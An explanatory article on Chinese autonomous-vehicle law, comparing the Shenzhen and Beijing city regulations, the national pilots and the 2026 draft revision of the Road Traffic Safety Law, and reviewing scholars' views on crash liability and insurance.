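# Chinese self-driving car regulation and legal scholarship: Shenzhen, Beijing and the national pilots

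## How China admits self-driving cars to public roads

Self-driving cars in China are governed by city regulations and by national ministry documents that set up road tests and pilots. The Road Traffic Safety Law, the national statute in force since 2004, is still written for cars with a licensed human at the wheel. Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, passed comprehensive regulations in June 2022, and Beijing followed at the end of 2024. In August 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, sent the national legislature a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. These texts determine which cars may drive themselves and where, who pays or is penalised when something goes wrong, and what the companies must record.

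### Automation levels and takeover

A national standard of August 2021, GB/T 40429-2021, sorts driving automation into six levels. (GB marks a national standard, and T means it is recommended, not mandatory.) Levels 0 and 1 cover emergency aids and simple assistance. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the system helps with part of the driving, but the human remains the driver throughout. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a human must take over when prompted. Level 4 (high automation) and Level 5 (full automation) don't need a human to take over, but Level 4 works only under set conditions, while Level 5 works in all conditions.

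The set conditions, called the system's designed operating conditions, are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances its maker built it for. A Level 3 system built for motorway traffic jams drives the car only in those jams. When the jam clears or a sensor fails, the system requests a takeover, in which control passes from the system to the human.

The law separates Level 2 driver assistance from Level 3 automated driving. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that this is because the user of an assistance system is still driving, while an automated system replaces the user as the driver (Liu, 2026, *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*). Zheng added that some users trust assistance systems too much, fail to take over in an emergency and crash.

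### The order of Chinese rules

Laws of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by the administrative regulations of the State Council, then the regulations of provincial and city people's congresses and the rules of individual ministries. Normative documents, the notices and guidelines through which departments do much of their daily governing, rank lowest.

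The legal scholars Yu Lingyun, Zhu Qin and Zheng Lin point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* that national policy on autonomous driving has so far consisted mostly of normative documents. Their article argues for Beijing's regulations, and Baidu and Huawei, which both develop autonomous-driving technology, funded part of the research. The scholars see a legal weakness in the national documents. These set qualifications for test companies, vehicles and test drivers in numbered articles, much as a statute would, but documents of that rank have doubtful authority to impose new duties.

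A city regulation has firmer authority, but ordinarily it may not contradict national law. Shenzhen is an exception because it is a special economic zone, one of the areas that China set aside from 1980 to try out market reforms. Article 84 of the Legislation Law confirms its power to legislate under a mandate from the National People's Congress. Inside the zone, its regulations may depart from particular national provisions as long as they follow the basic principles of national law. Shanghai's Pudong New Area has a similar power, but Beijing does not.

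The opening articles of the two city texts show the difference. The Shenzhen justice bureau's official English version, *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024), bases the city's rules on "the basic principles of relevant laws and administrative regulations". The Beijing People's Congress Standing Committee's *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024) bases Beijing's rules on the laws and administrative regulations themselves.

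### The two ordinary routes to compensation

Someone whom a car injures in China has two ordinary ways to get compensation, and both predate automation.

Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law governs motor accident liability, the ordinary duty of the vehicle's side to compensate people harmed in traffic. The insurer that issued the compulsory traffic insurance pays first, up to a fixed limit. If two motor vehicles collide, the party at fault pays the rest, and if both are at fault, they share it in proportion to their fault. If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle's side pays the rest, and nobody has to prove that it was at fault. It pays less if the pedestrian or cyclist is proven to be at fault. If the vehicle's side was not at fault, it still pays up to 10 percent, unless the pedestrian or cyclist caused the collision on purpose, in which case it pays nothing.

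Under the Civil Code's product liability rules, a producer or seller must compensate for harm caused by a defect, even without proof that the producer was at fault. The victim may claim from either, and whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other was responsible for the defect. The victim must ordinarily prove that there was a defect. In a self-driving car, the defect may lie in the design of the driving system, which is much harder for an outsider to prove than a snapped brake line.

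### The national procedure

Yu and colleagues describe the central government's plan as three phases: tests and demonstrations, then pilots for market access and road use, then the mass market.

The first phase follows trial rules that the ministries of industry and information technology, public security and transport issued in July 2021. The applicant, which must be a company or other legal entity registered in China, has to test the car on a closed site, submit a declaration that it is safe, and have the city or provincial authorities confirm the declaration. The traffic police then issue a temporary plate. After road-testing the vehicle for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving on the roads in question, the company may apply to run a demonstration, in which the vehicle carries people or goods. A test driver remains responsible for taking over. The local authorities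 may end the activity after a serious violation or a severe crash for which the test vehicle is mainly at fault.

None of this allows anyone to sell a self-driving car. The three ministries and the ministry of housing and urban-rural development opened a second phase for that purpose in November 2023, with a notice on market access and road use for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. A carmaker applies in a consortium with a "user", the company that will run the cars, and needs the backing of the city where they will drive. If the ministries select the consortium, the carmaker puts the model through tests and a safety assessment, then applies to the industry ministry for product access. The ministry can limit that access by place and time. The user then insures and registers the cars and puts them on the agreed roads. The authorities can suspend the pilot over violations, crashes or safety defects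 and, in serious cases, remove the participants.

The ministries announced nine consortia in June 2024, with BYD, NIO, Changan and BAIC among the carmakers. Selection allowed them to begin the tests, which no model had yet passed. The first two approvals, both for Level 3 cars, came in December 2025. A Changan model may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 kilometres an hour on certain expressways in Chongqing, and a model from BAIC's Arcfox brand may do so at up to 80 on certain expressways in Beijing. In both cases a company in the consortium operates the cars, and private buyers are not yet included.

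### Shenzhen admits the product

The clearest example of Shenzhen's special power is its product catalogue. A car model ordinarily has to appear in the national catalogue before anyone may sell or register it. Articles 20 to 24 of the Shenzhen regulations allow the city's industry department to set local standards and list models that meet them in a Shenzhen catalogue. The manufacturer submits documents for review, then sends the product to a testing body that the department recognises. A model listed in either catalogue is eligible for sale and registration in the city, though the department may restrict how and where a locally listed model operates.

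The traffic police register the car in a separate step. The car must send operating safety data to the city's supervision platform and carry third-party liability insurance on top of the compulsory cover. Cars that carry people also need passenger liability insurance. The manufacturer must file later updates to the driving system with the industry department. If the manufacturer confirms a dangerous defect, it must stop production and sale and recall the cars.

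Shenzhen's regulations cover road tests and demonstrations in a separate chapter, which broadly follows the national pattern. A company applies, the city departments confirm the application, and the company receives a temporary plate for use on roads and at hours the city has announced in advance. A company that has already carried out the same activity elsewhere can reuse its original papers but must add a new safety declaration for Shenzhen. Article 17 also lets the city open whole districts to testing and explore commercial pilots there.

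The regulations are stricter on driverless operation than their reputation suggests. Article 3 allows for a Level 4 car that still requests a takeover "in a specific environment", and Articles 34 and 35 accordingly require a driver at Level 4 as well as Level 3. The driver must sit in the driver's seat, watch the car and its surroundings, and be ready to take over at any time, which removes much of the benefit Level 3 is supposed to offer. Only a Level 5 car may go without a driver or manual controls, and only in areas and on road sections that the traffic police have designated. But the regulations define Level 5 as driving on all kinds of roads that a human driver could handle, so a robotaxi that works in one mapped district does not qualify. A driverless Level 4 service therefore seems to depend on the chapter on tests and demonstrations rather than on ordinary registration.

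### Beijing admits the activity

Beijing, which has no catalogue of its own, requires companies to obtain a series of permissions in order, under regulations in force since 1 April 2025.

Admission begins with a road test, for which the company applies to the city's economy and information technology bureau. The bureau organises a review and decides which roads can be used, and the traffic police issue a temporary plate. After completing the test and meeting set conditions, the company may apply for a demonstration with passengers or goods. The car then needs a safety assessment, which a panel of experts or a recognised testing body can carry out. If it passes, it can get a dedicated autonomous-vehicle plate, and the company can apply to the transport department for the final stage, the road pilot. For this, the company must show that it can run the service, bear liability and protect its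 networks and data. It also needs qualified safety staff and a plan that covers routes, vehicle numbers and emergencies.

The city government decides which areas and roads are open, and the transport department, with other departments, caps the number of vehicles for each use. Taxis, buses, freight, street cleaning and private cars are eligible, while school buses and dangerous goods are not. For driverless operation, Article 37 requires safety officers and remote monitoring staff "according to regulations", but does not specify that anyone has to sit in the car. Whether someone must is left to lower-ranking rules, which are easier to change. Yu and colleagues report that Beijing was already running commercial trials with remote monitoring and nobody from the operator on board.

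The sanctions are modest. A company that starts a road pilot without permission forfeits its earnings and may pay a fine of 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. Losing permission probably matters more than these penalties, and the city can end a pilot if neglected maintenance has serious consequences.

The city of Beijing leaves approval of private self-driving cars to the national government. Article 30 admits a self-driving car for personal use if it is in the product catalogue and meets national conditions. Beijing residents therefore cannot buy one until the ministries approve a model, although robotaxis already operate in the city.

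### Should cities legislate first?

Yu and colleagues argue that this local activity was the right place to start. They consider national legislation premature because the technology was immature and there was little commercial experience. Lawmakers also had few cases to learn from, because autonomous driving had expanded under close official supervision. Ride-hailing companies, by contrast, had grown aggressively before regulators caught up and left a long record of disputes. A national statute would affect insurance, product quality, mapping, data and criminal law at once, so a mistake in it would have wide effects, whereas a city can amend its regulations quickly and at lower cost. They cite the example of electric bicycles, for which provinces such as Jiangsu and Zhejiang worked out registration and anti-tampering rules before there were comprehensive national ones.

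The paper bases local rules on Article 82 of the Legislation Law, which lets localities act before the central government on matters not reserved for national legislation. It classes autonomous driving as traffic management, which localities may regulate. The argument is sound enough, but the paper also holds Beijing to the narrower list of subjects that binds ordinary cities, even though it later notes that Beijing ranks with the provinces.

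They sort the existing local laws into three models:

- Special-zone legislation, in Shenzhen and Pudong, which can depart from national provisions.
- Promotional legislation, in cities such as Suzhou, Wuxi and Hangzhou, which mostly encourages and supports the industry. The authors find little in it that anyone could enforce.
- Amendment of existing traffic regulations. Jiangsu province did this in 2023, adding articles on definitions, driving data and violations but leaving access and registration to other rules.

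Beijing could not use the first model and found the other two too weak, so it wrote a separate regulation within the limits of national law.

Their argument about regulatory competition deserves the most suspicion. They expect cities with lenient rules to attract companies and investment, which may well be true. But a company that funds such research would welcome that conclusion, and they do not ask what happens to safety when cities compete on leniency. There is also some tension in calling the law the largest barrier to the industry in Beijing, ahead of technology and cost, after giving immature technology as the first reason to hold off on a national statute.

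City rules diverge and stop at the city boundary, an objection the paper largely concedes. It notes that Shenzhen and Pudong assign crash liability differently, which it calls harmful to the unity of the legal system, and that vehicle standards are national because drivers cross provincial lines. A car listed only in Shenzhen's catalogue has no right to drive itself in neighbouring Dongguan. This hardly matters for a robotaxi that never leaves its district, but it defeats the purpose of a self-driving family car. Beijing has tried to soften the problem by recognising tests done elsewhere and working with neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, and in April 2024 autonomous trucks began running between the three. Recognising another city's tests reduces paperwork, but a car can still face different rules during a single trip.

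### National consolidation

Two national measures would close much of this gap. One is GB 44721-2026, a safety standard for automated driving systems that is due to apply from 1 July 2027. It is mandatory for manufacturers, unlike the voluntary standards marked GB/T. Yu and colleagues had named the lack of access standards, for both the whole vehicle and its driving system, as a major obstacle to the market, and one that cities could do little about.

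The other is the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. In an unofficial English translation of the draft, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, Article 95 defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs all driving tasks in the driver's place under its designed operating conditions. This covers Level 3 and above, though the definition doesn't mention levels. A car with only assistance functions counts as an ordinary car, as does an automated car whose system is off.

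Under Article 96, a manufacturer or importer that seeks market access must first have the vehicle pass a test of compliance with traffic rules at a qualified testing body. The vehicle must then be registered, as Wu (2026) also reports in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*. Only after registration may the user switch the system on, and only within its designed operating conditions. The manufacturer must ensure that the system cannot be switched on outside those conditions. Under Article 101, the authorities could order a manufacturer to suspend or withdraw a system that poses a risk to road safety. The same chapter would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations and would require compulsory insurance.

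Article 103 leaves the content of the compliance test to later rules from the ministry of public security and other departments. The chapter also does not specify what happens to Shenzhen's catalogue or the areas that cities designate, so local permissions could well continue alongside the national ones. Still, Zheng Zhifeng told Liu that with this chapter a Chinese law would recognise self-driving cars as lawful for the first time, which no ministry notice could do.

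The draft has not yet become law. The Standing Committee gave it a first reading in the session that opened on 25 August 2026 (Xinhua, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议在京举行*, 2026). It was released for 30 days of public comment on 28 August (Ziniu News, *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定*, 2026), and the comment period closed on 26 September. Such bills normally need three readings. The draft was not on the agenda for the next session, on 2 to 6 November (Legal Daily, *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行*, 2026), or on the list of bills that members took up on the opening day (Xinhua, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京举行*, 2026). As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign of a second reading, and the 2004 law, as last amended in 2021, remained in force.

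## Who answers for a crash or a traffic violation

Until the revised law passes, who is responsible for a self-driving car depends on the city, the permission under which the car is driving, and whether the issue is a traffic violation or compensation. Police punish a violation with demerit points or a fine, which goes to the treasury. Compensation goes to the injured person, and the amount depends on the loss. Running a red light on an empty street is a violation but leaves nobody to compensate, and a pedestrian may be owed compensation even if the car that hit them broke no rule. Chinese rules for automated cars sometimes make one person responsible for the violation and another for the compensation.

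### Shenzhen: the driver pays first

Chapter VII of Shenzhen's regulations covers traffic violations and crashes, but only for lawfully registered cars. If the car has a driver, the police punish the driver for a violation (Article 51), and the driver must pay any compensation the car's side owes after a crash (Article 53). Neither article makes an exception for when the system was driving. If a fully automated (Level 5) car has no driver, the police punish its owner and manager instead, but without demerit points, and the owner and manager must pay any compensation. The regulations do not specify how an owner and a separate manager, such as a leasing company and its customer, should divide that compensation.

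Under Article 54, if a defect in the car caused the damage, the driver, owner or manager who has paid compensation may claim it back from the manufacturer or seller.

This arrangement is good for the victim, who can tell at the scene whom to claim from and does not have to find out whether a human or a computer was driving, or prove a flaw in the software. There should also be money to pay the claim, because registration requires third-party insurance, although the regulations set no minimum amount. The victim can still sue the manufacturer or seller under the national product liability rules.

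The driver is in a much weaker position. To obtain recourse, the driver must prove that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the crash, against the company that knows the system best. Article 55 allows data from the car, the roadside or the city's platform to serve as an important basis for deciding responsibility, but it does not shift the burden of proof. The manufacturer can also easily argue that an attentive driver would have prevented the crash, since the driver has to supervise the system throughout.

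Some crashes involve no defect at all. A system can work as designed, and as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and still hit someone. Article 54 then gives the driver nothing to recover, and the driver bears the uninsured part of the loss for driving that the car did. (An employee driving for work is better off, because the Civil Code ordinarily makes the employer pay.)

### Beijing drops its liability clause

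Beijing at first planned a different test for crashes, based on whether the system was active. Under Article 29 of its June 2024 consultation draft, existing law would apply if the system was off. If it was on, the owner or manager would have to pay what the car's side owed, and could then recover the money from the producer, the seller or anyone else responsible. For violations, Article 27 followed the Shenzhen pattern. The police would deal with the driver if there was one in the car, and otherwise with the owner or manager. Someone who borrowed a friend's Level 3 car could therefore have been fined for the system's mistake while the friend paid for the damage.

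Beijing dropped both articles from the regulations it adopted in December 2024, probably because civil liability is largely a matter for national law and Beijing, unlike Shenzhen, has no power to depart from it. Article 31 of the adopted regulations has the traffic police investigate and handle violations and crashes under national rules, and no other article determines who compensates a victim.

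Press accounts conflict on how Beijing's regulations treat crash liability. MLex's *Chinese capital expands autonomous vehicle use, defers liability decision* (2025) reports that the city put off deciding the issue. CleanTechnica's *China's Most Updated Autonomous Driving Framework Makes Both Carmakers & Operators* describes the same regulations as part of the world's clearest liability system, in which a crash investigation starts with the manufacturer and the operator.

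The regulations support MLex's reading. CleanTechnica relies on Article 35, which it translates as giving the manufacturer "the main responsibility for vehicle quality and consistency of production". The Chinese term for "main responsibility", *zhuti zeren*, is a stock regulatory phrase for an organisation's duty to answer to the authorities for a task. Article 35 lists it alongside duties to test products, manage software updates and inform users, and contains nothing about crashes or victims. The operator's duty in Article 36, which CleanTechnica also cites, concerns safe operation and maintenance. A breach of either duty might help a victim argue that a company was at fault, but neither article creates a right to compensation.

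CleanTechnica also quotes a Shanghai rule under which the company operating the car "shall first bear the corresponding compensation liability" and may then recover the money from the manufacturer or others. Beijing drafted a compensation rule of this kind but later removed it.

A victim in Beijing can still bring the ordinary claims for motor accident and product liability, but the city has not settled who counts as the vehicle's side when the system is driving. This gap matters less for robotaxis than for privately owned cars, whose owners may not be the obvious party to sue or be able to pay. A robotaxi's operating company is the obvious party to sue, and it can probably pay because Article 42 requires it to buy compulsory traffic insurance, carrier's liability insurance and supplementary commercial cover.

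### Tests and pilots: the company pays

Much of the automated driving on Chinese roads takes place under test and pilot permissions, where the Shenzhen regulations' articles on crashes do not apply. Under Article 19 of those regulations, violations and crashes during tests and demonstrations are handled under the rules of the departments in charge.

Those rules assign responsibility to the company that holds the permission. The consultation draft of the national road-test rules defines the testing company as the unit that applies for the test, organises it and bears the corresponding responsibility, and Shenzhen uses almost the same words in Article 11. Under requirements published by Shantou, another city in Guangdong province, a testing company must have enough money to compensate for injuries and property damage. If several companies run a demonstration together, they must sign an agreement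 that divides tort liability between them. This agreement settles which of them finally bears the loss, but it cannot bind a victim who never signed it.

The phrase "corresponding responsibility" is imprecise. It identifies a company that must be able to pay, but ordinary traffic and tort law still determines whether that company owes anything and how much.

In the national pilots, the company that runs the cars (the "user") takes over this role. According to the law firm Han Kun, the ministries' November 2023 guide sets requirements for the user on bearing crash liability, monitoring the cars in real time and managing safety staff. Han Kun infers that only a company with full operating capabilities could qualify. A safety operator must also sit in the driver's seat. If one of the Level 3 cars approved for Chongqing or Beijing injured someone, the victim would presumably turn to the operating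 company before the employee at the wheel or the carmaker.

### Article 97: the manufacturer answers to the police

Under Article 97 of the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the manufacturer or importer, rather than the driver, would answer for violations an automated car commits while its system is active. The company must "accept handling" (*jieshou chuli*), in the Chinese wording that Wu reports, which means the police proceed against it as they would otherwise proceed against a driver. English versions are less clear. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) describes the company as "responsible for handling the violation", which could be read to mean that it processes its own case.

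If a manufacturer or importer believes the violation had nothing to do with the automated function, the article requires it to prove this. That should be easy if the police stopped the car because mud covered its number plate. If the car ran a red light and the company contends that the person inside was pressing the accelerator, it will need records to show it. Placing the burden of proof on the company is sensible because it built the system and is far better placed than the driver to explain what the system did.

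The company's burden arises only once it is clear that the system was active, and Article 97 does not specify who must establish that. Under Article 120, when a camera records a violation, the police notify the car's registered owner and manager, so a private owner may well receive the notice first and have to point out that the car was driving itself.

For a Level 3 car with someone in the driver's seat, Article 97 is the opposite of Shenzhen's Article 51. The draft does not specify whether Shenzhen could keep its own rule. Article 103 leaves the procedure for handling violations to the Ministry of Public Security and other departments. The chapter on automated cars contains no scale of fines for manufacturers and no substitute for demerit points.

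Zhang Li, vice-dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told the business newspaper Yicai that "handling" should mean more than punishment, and that its main purpose is to make companies improve their technology so that they avoid new risks. That seems right, because an ordinary traffic fine is trivial to a carmaker, and a software error can recur in every car that runs the software.

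Zhang also noticed that the draft imposes most of its duties on companies and few on users. Some owners may drive cars with hacked, altered or tricked systems. Article 96 forbids unauthorised changes to the automated function, but a violation by an altered system is still related to that function, so Article 97, read literally, could hold the manufacturer responsible for the owner's tampering.

### Article 99: insurance first, details later

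Article 99 extends compulsory traffic insurance to automated cars and leaves the specific measures to the State Council. It also encourages manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial insurance. The compulsory insurance matters most to victims, because they can still be paid without anyone working out who or what was driving.

The article does not settle who buys the policy. Article 22 of the draft requires the owner or manager of any motor vehicle to buy insurance and ties the premium to the vehicle's violations and crashes. If premiums for automated cars were set the same way, an owner's premium could rise because of violations for which the manufacturer had been held responsible. The State Council could avoid this by charging the manufacturer part of the premium or by excluding those violations from the calculation.

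Zheng Fei, a professor at Zhang's university who advised the government on the autonomous-driving provisions, defended the lack of detail to Yicai. Zheng argued that a statute should not fix premiums and coverage limits too early, because they depend on technology and on data that insurers do not yet have. Zheng expects owners to keep ordinary car insurance and carmakers to insure their product liability, but warned that the market still lacks mature tools for transferring the risk.

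### The draft does not settle crash compensation

Much of the press coverage has gone further than the draft. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer "will be held responsible" if an accident happens with automation active, and quotes Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, saying much the same. Huang's *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (2026) treats violations and crashes as one question and gives the same answer for both. Even Zheng Zhifeng, the law professor in Chongqing, explained the clause on violations to Liu in terms of accidents, saying that when the system is driving, it is no longer appropriate to hold the driver responsible for a crash.

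That may be a good principle, but Article 97 applies it only to violations. Three other articles deal with crashes:

- Article 98 lets the police retrieve the car's data and requires the manufacturer or importer to cooperate with the investigation.
- Article 91 keeps the existing rules on who pays and in what order.
- Article 93 keeps manufacturers and sellers liable for defective vehicles and parts "in accordance with the law", which brings the victim back to ordinary product liability.

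None of them makes the manufacturer pay simply because its system was driving.

Article 97 could still influence compensation indirectly. After a crash, the police issue a written determination of its causes and each party's responsibility, and a violation often weighs heavily in it. This matters most when two motor vehicles collide, because compensation then depends on fault. The other motorist needs a way to attribute fault to a car that nobody was driving, and the draft contains no rule for doing so.

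Zheng Fei told Yicai that the draft mainly settles how the authorities handle violations, and that civil compensation, product liability and criminal liability need further rules. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) reports the same view. In the Yicai article, Zhang Li says it may be too early to cover civil liability in the traffic law, because lawmakers would have to add manufacturers, service operators and system developers to the humans who have traditionally been liable.

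Zhang's caution is persuasive on how those companies should finally share a loss, because that depends on technology and contracts that are still changing. It is less persuasive on who should pay the victim first, which Shenzhen settled in two sentences in 2022 and Beijing's consultation draft addressed in one. A similar national rule would still let the companies dispute their shares afterwards.

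### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a Level 3 car is driving itself within its designed operating conditions, with its owner in the driver's seat. It fails to give way at a crossing and injures a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. The losses come to 1,000,000 yuan.

The compulsory insurer pays first. Under the limits introduced in September 2020, it pays up to 180,000 yuan for death or disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property damage. If the losses reach all three limits, the insurer pays the pedestrian 200,000 yuan, leaving 800,000 still to be paid. The table's figures for the draft depend on the State Council keeping the same limits.

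| | Shenzhen | Beijing | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurer pays | 200,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan |
| Who owes the other 800,000, with a driver aboard | The driver | The vehicle's side, under national law | The vehicle's side |
| Who owes it with no driver aboard | The owner and manager (Level 5 only) | The vehicle's side, in practice probably the operating company | The vehicle's side, probably the owner, manager or operator |
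| Who answers for the violation | The driver, or the owner and manager if there is no driver | Whoever national rules determine | The manufacturer or importer |

In Shenzhen, a driver with 500,000 yuan of commercial third-party cover must personally pay the remaining 300,000. The driver can claim that sum from the manufacturer or seller under Article 54 only by proving that a defect in the system caused the crash. In that case, the commercial insurer would normally pursue them for its own 500,000 as well.

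The same owner would probably have to pay in Beijing too, because a court applying national law would most naturally treat the owner at the wheel as the party responsible for the vehicle. The owner could argue that the system was the real driver, and no article of the city's regulations settles this. The case is hypothetical for now because private buyers cannot yet own an approved Level 3 car.

Under the draft, the manufacturer would answer for the failure to give way. If the fine were 200 yuan, the manufacturer would pay it, but the vehicle's side would remain liable for the 800,000 yuan unless someone proved a defect.

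If nobody is in the driver's seat, the car cannot be Level 3. Shenzhen's rule for driverless cars covers only registered Level 5 cars, and it makes the owner and manager liable for the 800,000 yuan instead of the driver, with the same right of recourse. A driverless Level 4 robotaxi on a demonstration permit would fall outside that rule, and the claim would go to the company holding the permit. Under the draft, the manufacturer answers for a traffic violation whether or not anyone is in the driver's seat, even if a separate robotaxi company owns and runs the car.

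## How legal scholars divide liability between driver, owner and manufacturer

Chinese legal scholars mostly agree that the driver should be liable in a car with only Level 2 driver assistance. They disagree about Level 3 and above, partly because some are asking who should pay the victim and others are asking who should bear the final loss. These can be different parties. Under Shenzhen's recourse rule, for example, the driver pays first but can recover the money if a defect caused the crash.

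### Motor accident liability with recourse

The most cautious position is to keep Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law. The victim can claim immediately from the vehicle's side, as under Shenzhen's rule, and the courts can later shift the loss to the manufacturer if the car was defective.

Shenzhen's lawmakers reasoned that existing law could deal with any car that has a driver, and that only driverless cars needed a new rule. Shen Jianbo (2024) quotes their explanation in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* and objects that they gave too little reason why a Level 3 driver should pay for driving that the system did.

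After a crash, the police assign each party full, main, equal or secondary responsibility, which judges generally convert into 100, 70, 50 or 30 percent of the damages. A claim against the manufacturer requires proof of a defect, a loss and a causal link. According to Shen, victims therefore usually sue the driver, or the driver and the manufacturer together.

But the position has a gap, because Chinese civil law understands fault as a state of mind, either intention or negligence, and a driving system has neither. If a system hits a pedestrian and neither the pedestrian nor the person at the wheel is to blame, Article 76's rule of full payment and its 10 percent limit both seem to apply. The prevailing reading is that the article imposes liability without fault, which favours full payment. Shen counts Yang Lixin (2008) and Zheng Zhifeng (2021) among a minority who read it as presuming fault.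 On that reading, a driver could try to avoid most of the payment by proving that they had done everything required of them.

### Product liability while the system drives

Yang Lixin (2025), in *Comparative Study on the Liability Rules for Traffic Accidents of Autonomous Vehicles*, bases liability on whether the automated function was active. The traditional traffic rules ("human" liability) apply if it was inactive, while product liability ("vehicle" liability) applies in principle if it was active, so the producer or seller pays. Yang accepts that the product liability rules need additions to cover such accidents. Huang Jingxuan (2024), in *Research on the Identification of Tort Liability Subjects in Driverless Car Traffic Accidents*, also holds that producers and sellers, rather than users, should be liable at high levels of automation.

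The main argument for this position is that the manufacturer controls the system by designing and updating it, while a person whom the law allows to stop driving cannot prevent its mistakes. The manufacturer can also spread the cost of crashes over every car it sells. Shenzhen's rule differs from Yang's approach because it depends on whether the car has a driver, regardless of whether the system was driving.

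*Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* (2025), an article in the *World Electric Vehicle Journal*, compares China with ten or so other countries and sorts their approaches into four regimes:

- Driver liability.
- Manufacturer and operator liability.
- System liability, in which one authorised company answers for how the system behaves, as in Britain.
- Composite liability, which divides the loss among several parties.

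The article proposes that the driver be liable up to Level 2. At Level 3, liability would depend on the road. On expressways and approved pilot routes, the manufacturer and system developer would be primarily liable, and the driver would bear supplementary liability for breaking the operating rules or ignoring a takeover request. On complex urban and rural roads, the operator would share liability for poor maintenance or late updates. On unsuitable roads, the human alone would be liable. At Levels 4 and 5, manufacturers, operators and developers would be jointly liable to the victim and settle their shares among themselves.

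Joint liability is the best part of this scheme because a victim would not have to trace the crash to a sensor, an algorithm or a remote operator. The Level 3 part is less convincing because one trip can cross all three kinds of road, and the driver may not know which rule applies. A Level 3 driver would also be expected to keep monitoring, which has the same drawback as in Shenzhen.

### Liability of the owner or manager

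Under a third position, the owner or manager is liable even if they were not careless. The reasons are that the owner put the car on the road and benefits from it, can be identified from registration records, and usually holds the insurance. Shenzhen applies this rule to Level 5 cars without a driver. According to *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts*, Hefei and Hangzhou also hold the owner or manager liable when no human driver is present.

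This would change the ordinary rule. Shen explains that under Article 1209 of the Civil Code, the user of a borrowed or rented car is liable, and the owner pays only for their own fault. In a 2021 case in Guangxi, a man left his car and keys at home, and his brother took the car and killed someone else on the road. The court made the owner pay 30 percent of what insurance did not cover, because he had looked after the car carelessly. Courts and scholars normally take the "user" to be the driver, so a driverless car has no user in this sense, and the owner is the obvious substitute.

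*Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* objects that such rules separate liability from control. The objection is fair if the owner is left with the loss, but weaker if the owner only has to pay first, insurance covers the sum, and the money can in practice be recovered from the manufacturer.

### Insurance and funds

Other scholars propose paying victims from a pool of money before deciding who was responsible. *A Study on the Tort Liability for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) proposes that insurance should pay first when a private car causes harm. The car itself, as a legal person with its own assets, would pay any amount above the insured limit and could then recover that money from whoever was responsible. For vehicles in public use, the industry would pay through a common fund.

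Xu Zhongyuan (2019), in *论智能汽车侵权责任立法*, also proposed a limited "instrumental personality" for smart cars. Feng Jue argued in a newspaper article that June that robots were not yet legal persons, and addressed the subject again in a paper for a Chinese-Japanese symposium, *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*. Feng holds that advocates of creating such a person must show why it is necessary, and opposes the idea after examining which assets would cover its liabilities. The objection is persuasive because a statute can set up a fund without making the car its owner. In practical terms, the 2026 draft has since moved toward Feng's position by placing duties on companies and requiring compulsory traffic insurance.

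Insurance alone does not determine who finally pays. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* describes a 2018 British law under which the insurer compensates the victim and may then claim from the manufacturer. A Chinese insurer making the same claim would still have to prove a defect, using data that the manufacturer holds. The article also suggests reinsurance or special funds for very large losses.

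### The weak points of product liability

All of these schemes eventually depend on product liability, either for the victim's claim or for recourse. Article 46 of the Product Quality Law treats a product as defective if it poses an unreasonable danger or fails an applicable safety standard. In the cases Shen collects, failing a standard is enough to establish a defect, but passing one does not rule a defect out. A court in Henan found a firework defective after it flew sideways and blinded a spectator in one eye, even though its producer had inspection reports showing compliance. By the same logic, a car could be defective even if it passed the driving-system standard GB 44721-2026.

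**Learning systems.** Pi Yong (2022), in *On the Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer's Criminal Liability*, warns that software which keeps learning after delivery will differ from what the manufacturer sold. It may learn from bad traffic, and its later changes may break the causal link between the manufacturer's work and a crash. Pi would require manufacturers to keep the software closed and release only reviewed changes, but concedes that blocking learning would hold the technology back. If the software were closed in this way, experts could test the version that was running, which makes the problem manageable. Letting cars learn on the road is also a design decision for which the manufacturer can be liable.

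Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020), in *The Challenge of AI Damage to Traditional Tort Law and Legislative Response*, would reverse the burden of proof for design defects and make designers liable without fault. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) would let courts presume causation. A manufacturer could still rebut that presumption with its own data, much as it would already be expected to do for traffic violations under Article 97 of the draft. It could object that, without such data, it would pay for crashes nobody can explain, including some that drivers caused.

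**Undiscoverable defects.** Article 41 of the Product Quality Law excuses a producer if science and technology could not have revealed the defect when the product entered circulation. Manufacturers of driving systems might invoke this defence often, because no test covers every situation on the road. Pi argues that the systems' general weaknesses, such as poor recognition in very bright or dim light, are already known, so manufacturers cannot call them undiscoverable. This argument does not cover a new kind of failure. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* proposes restricting the defence according to the product's risk and requiring producers to monitor products after sale.

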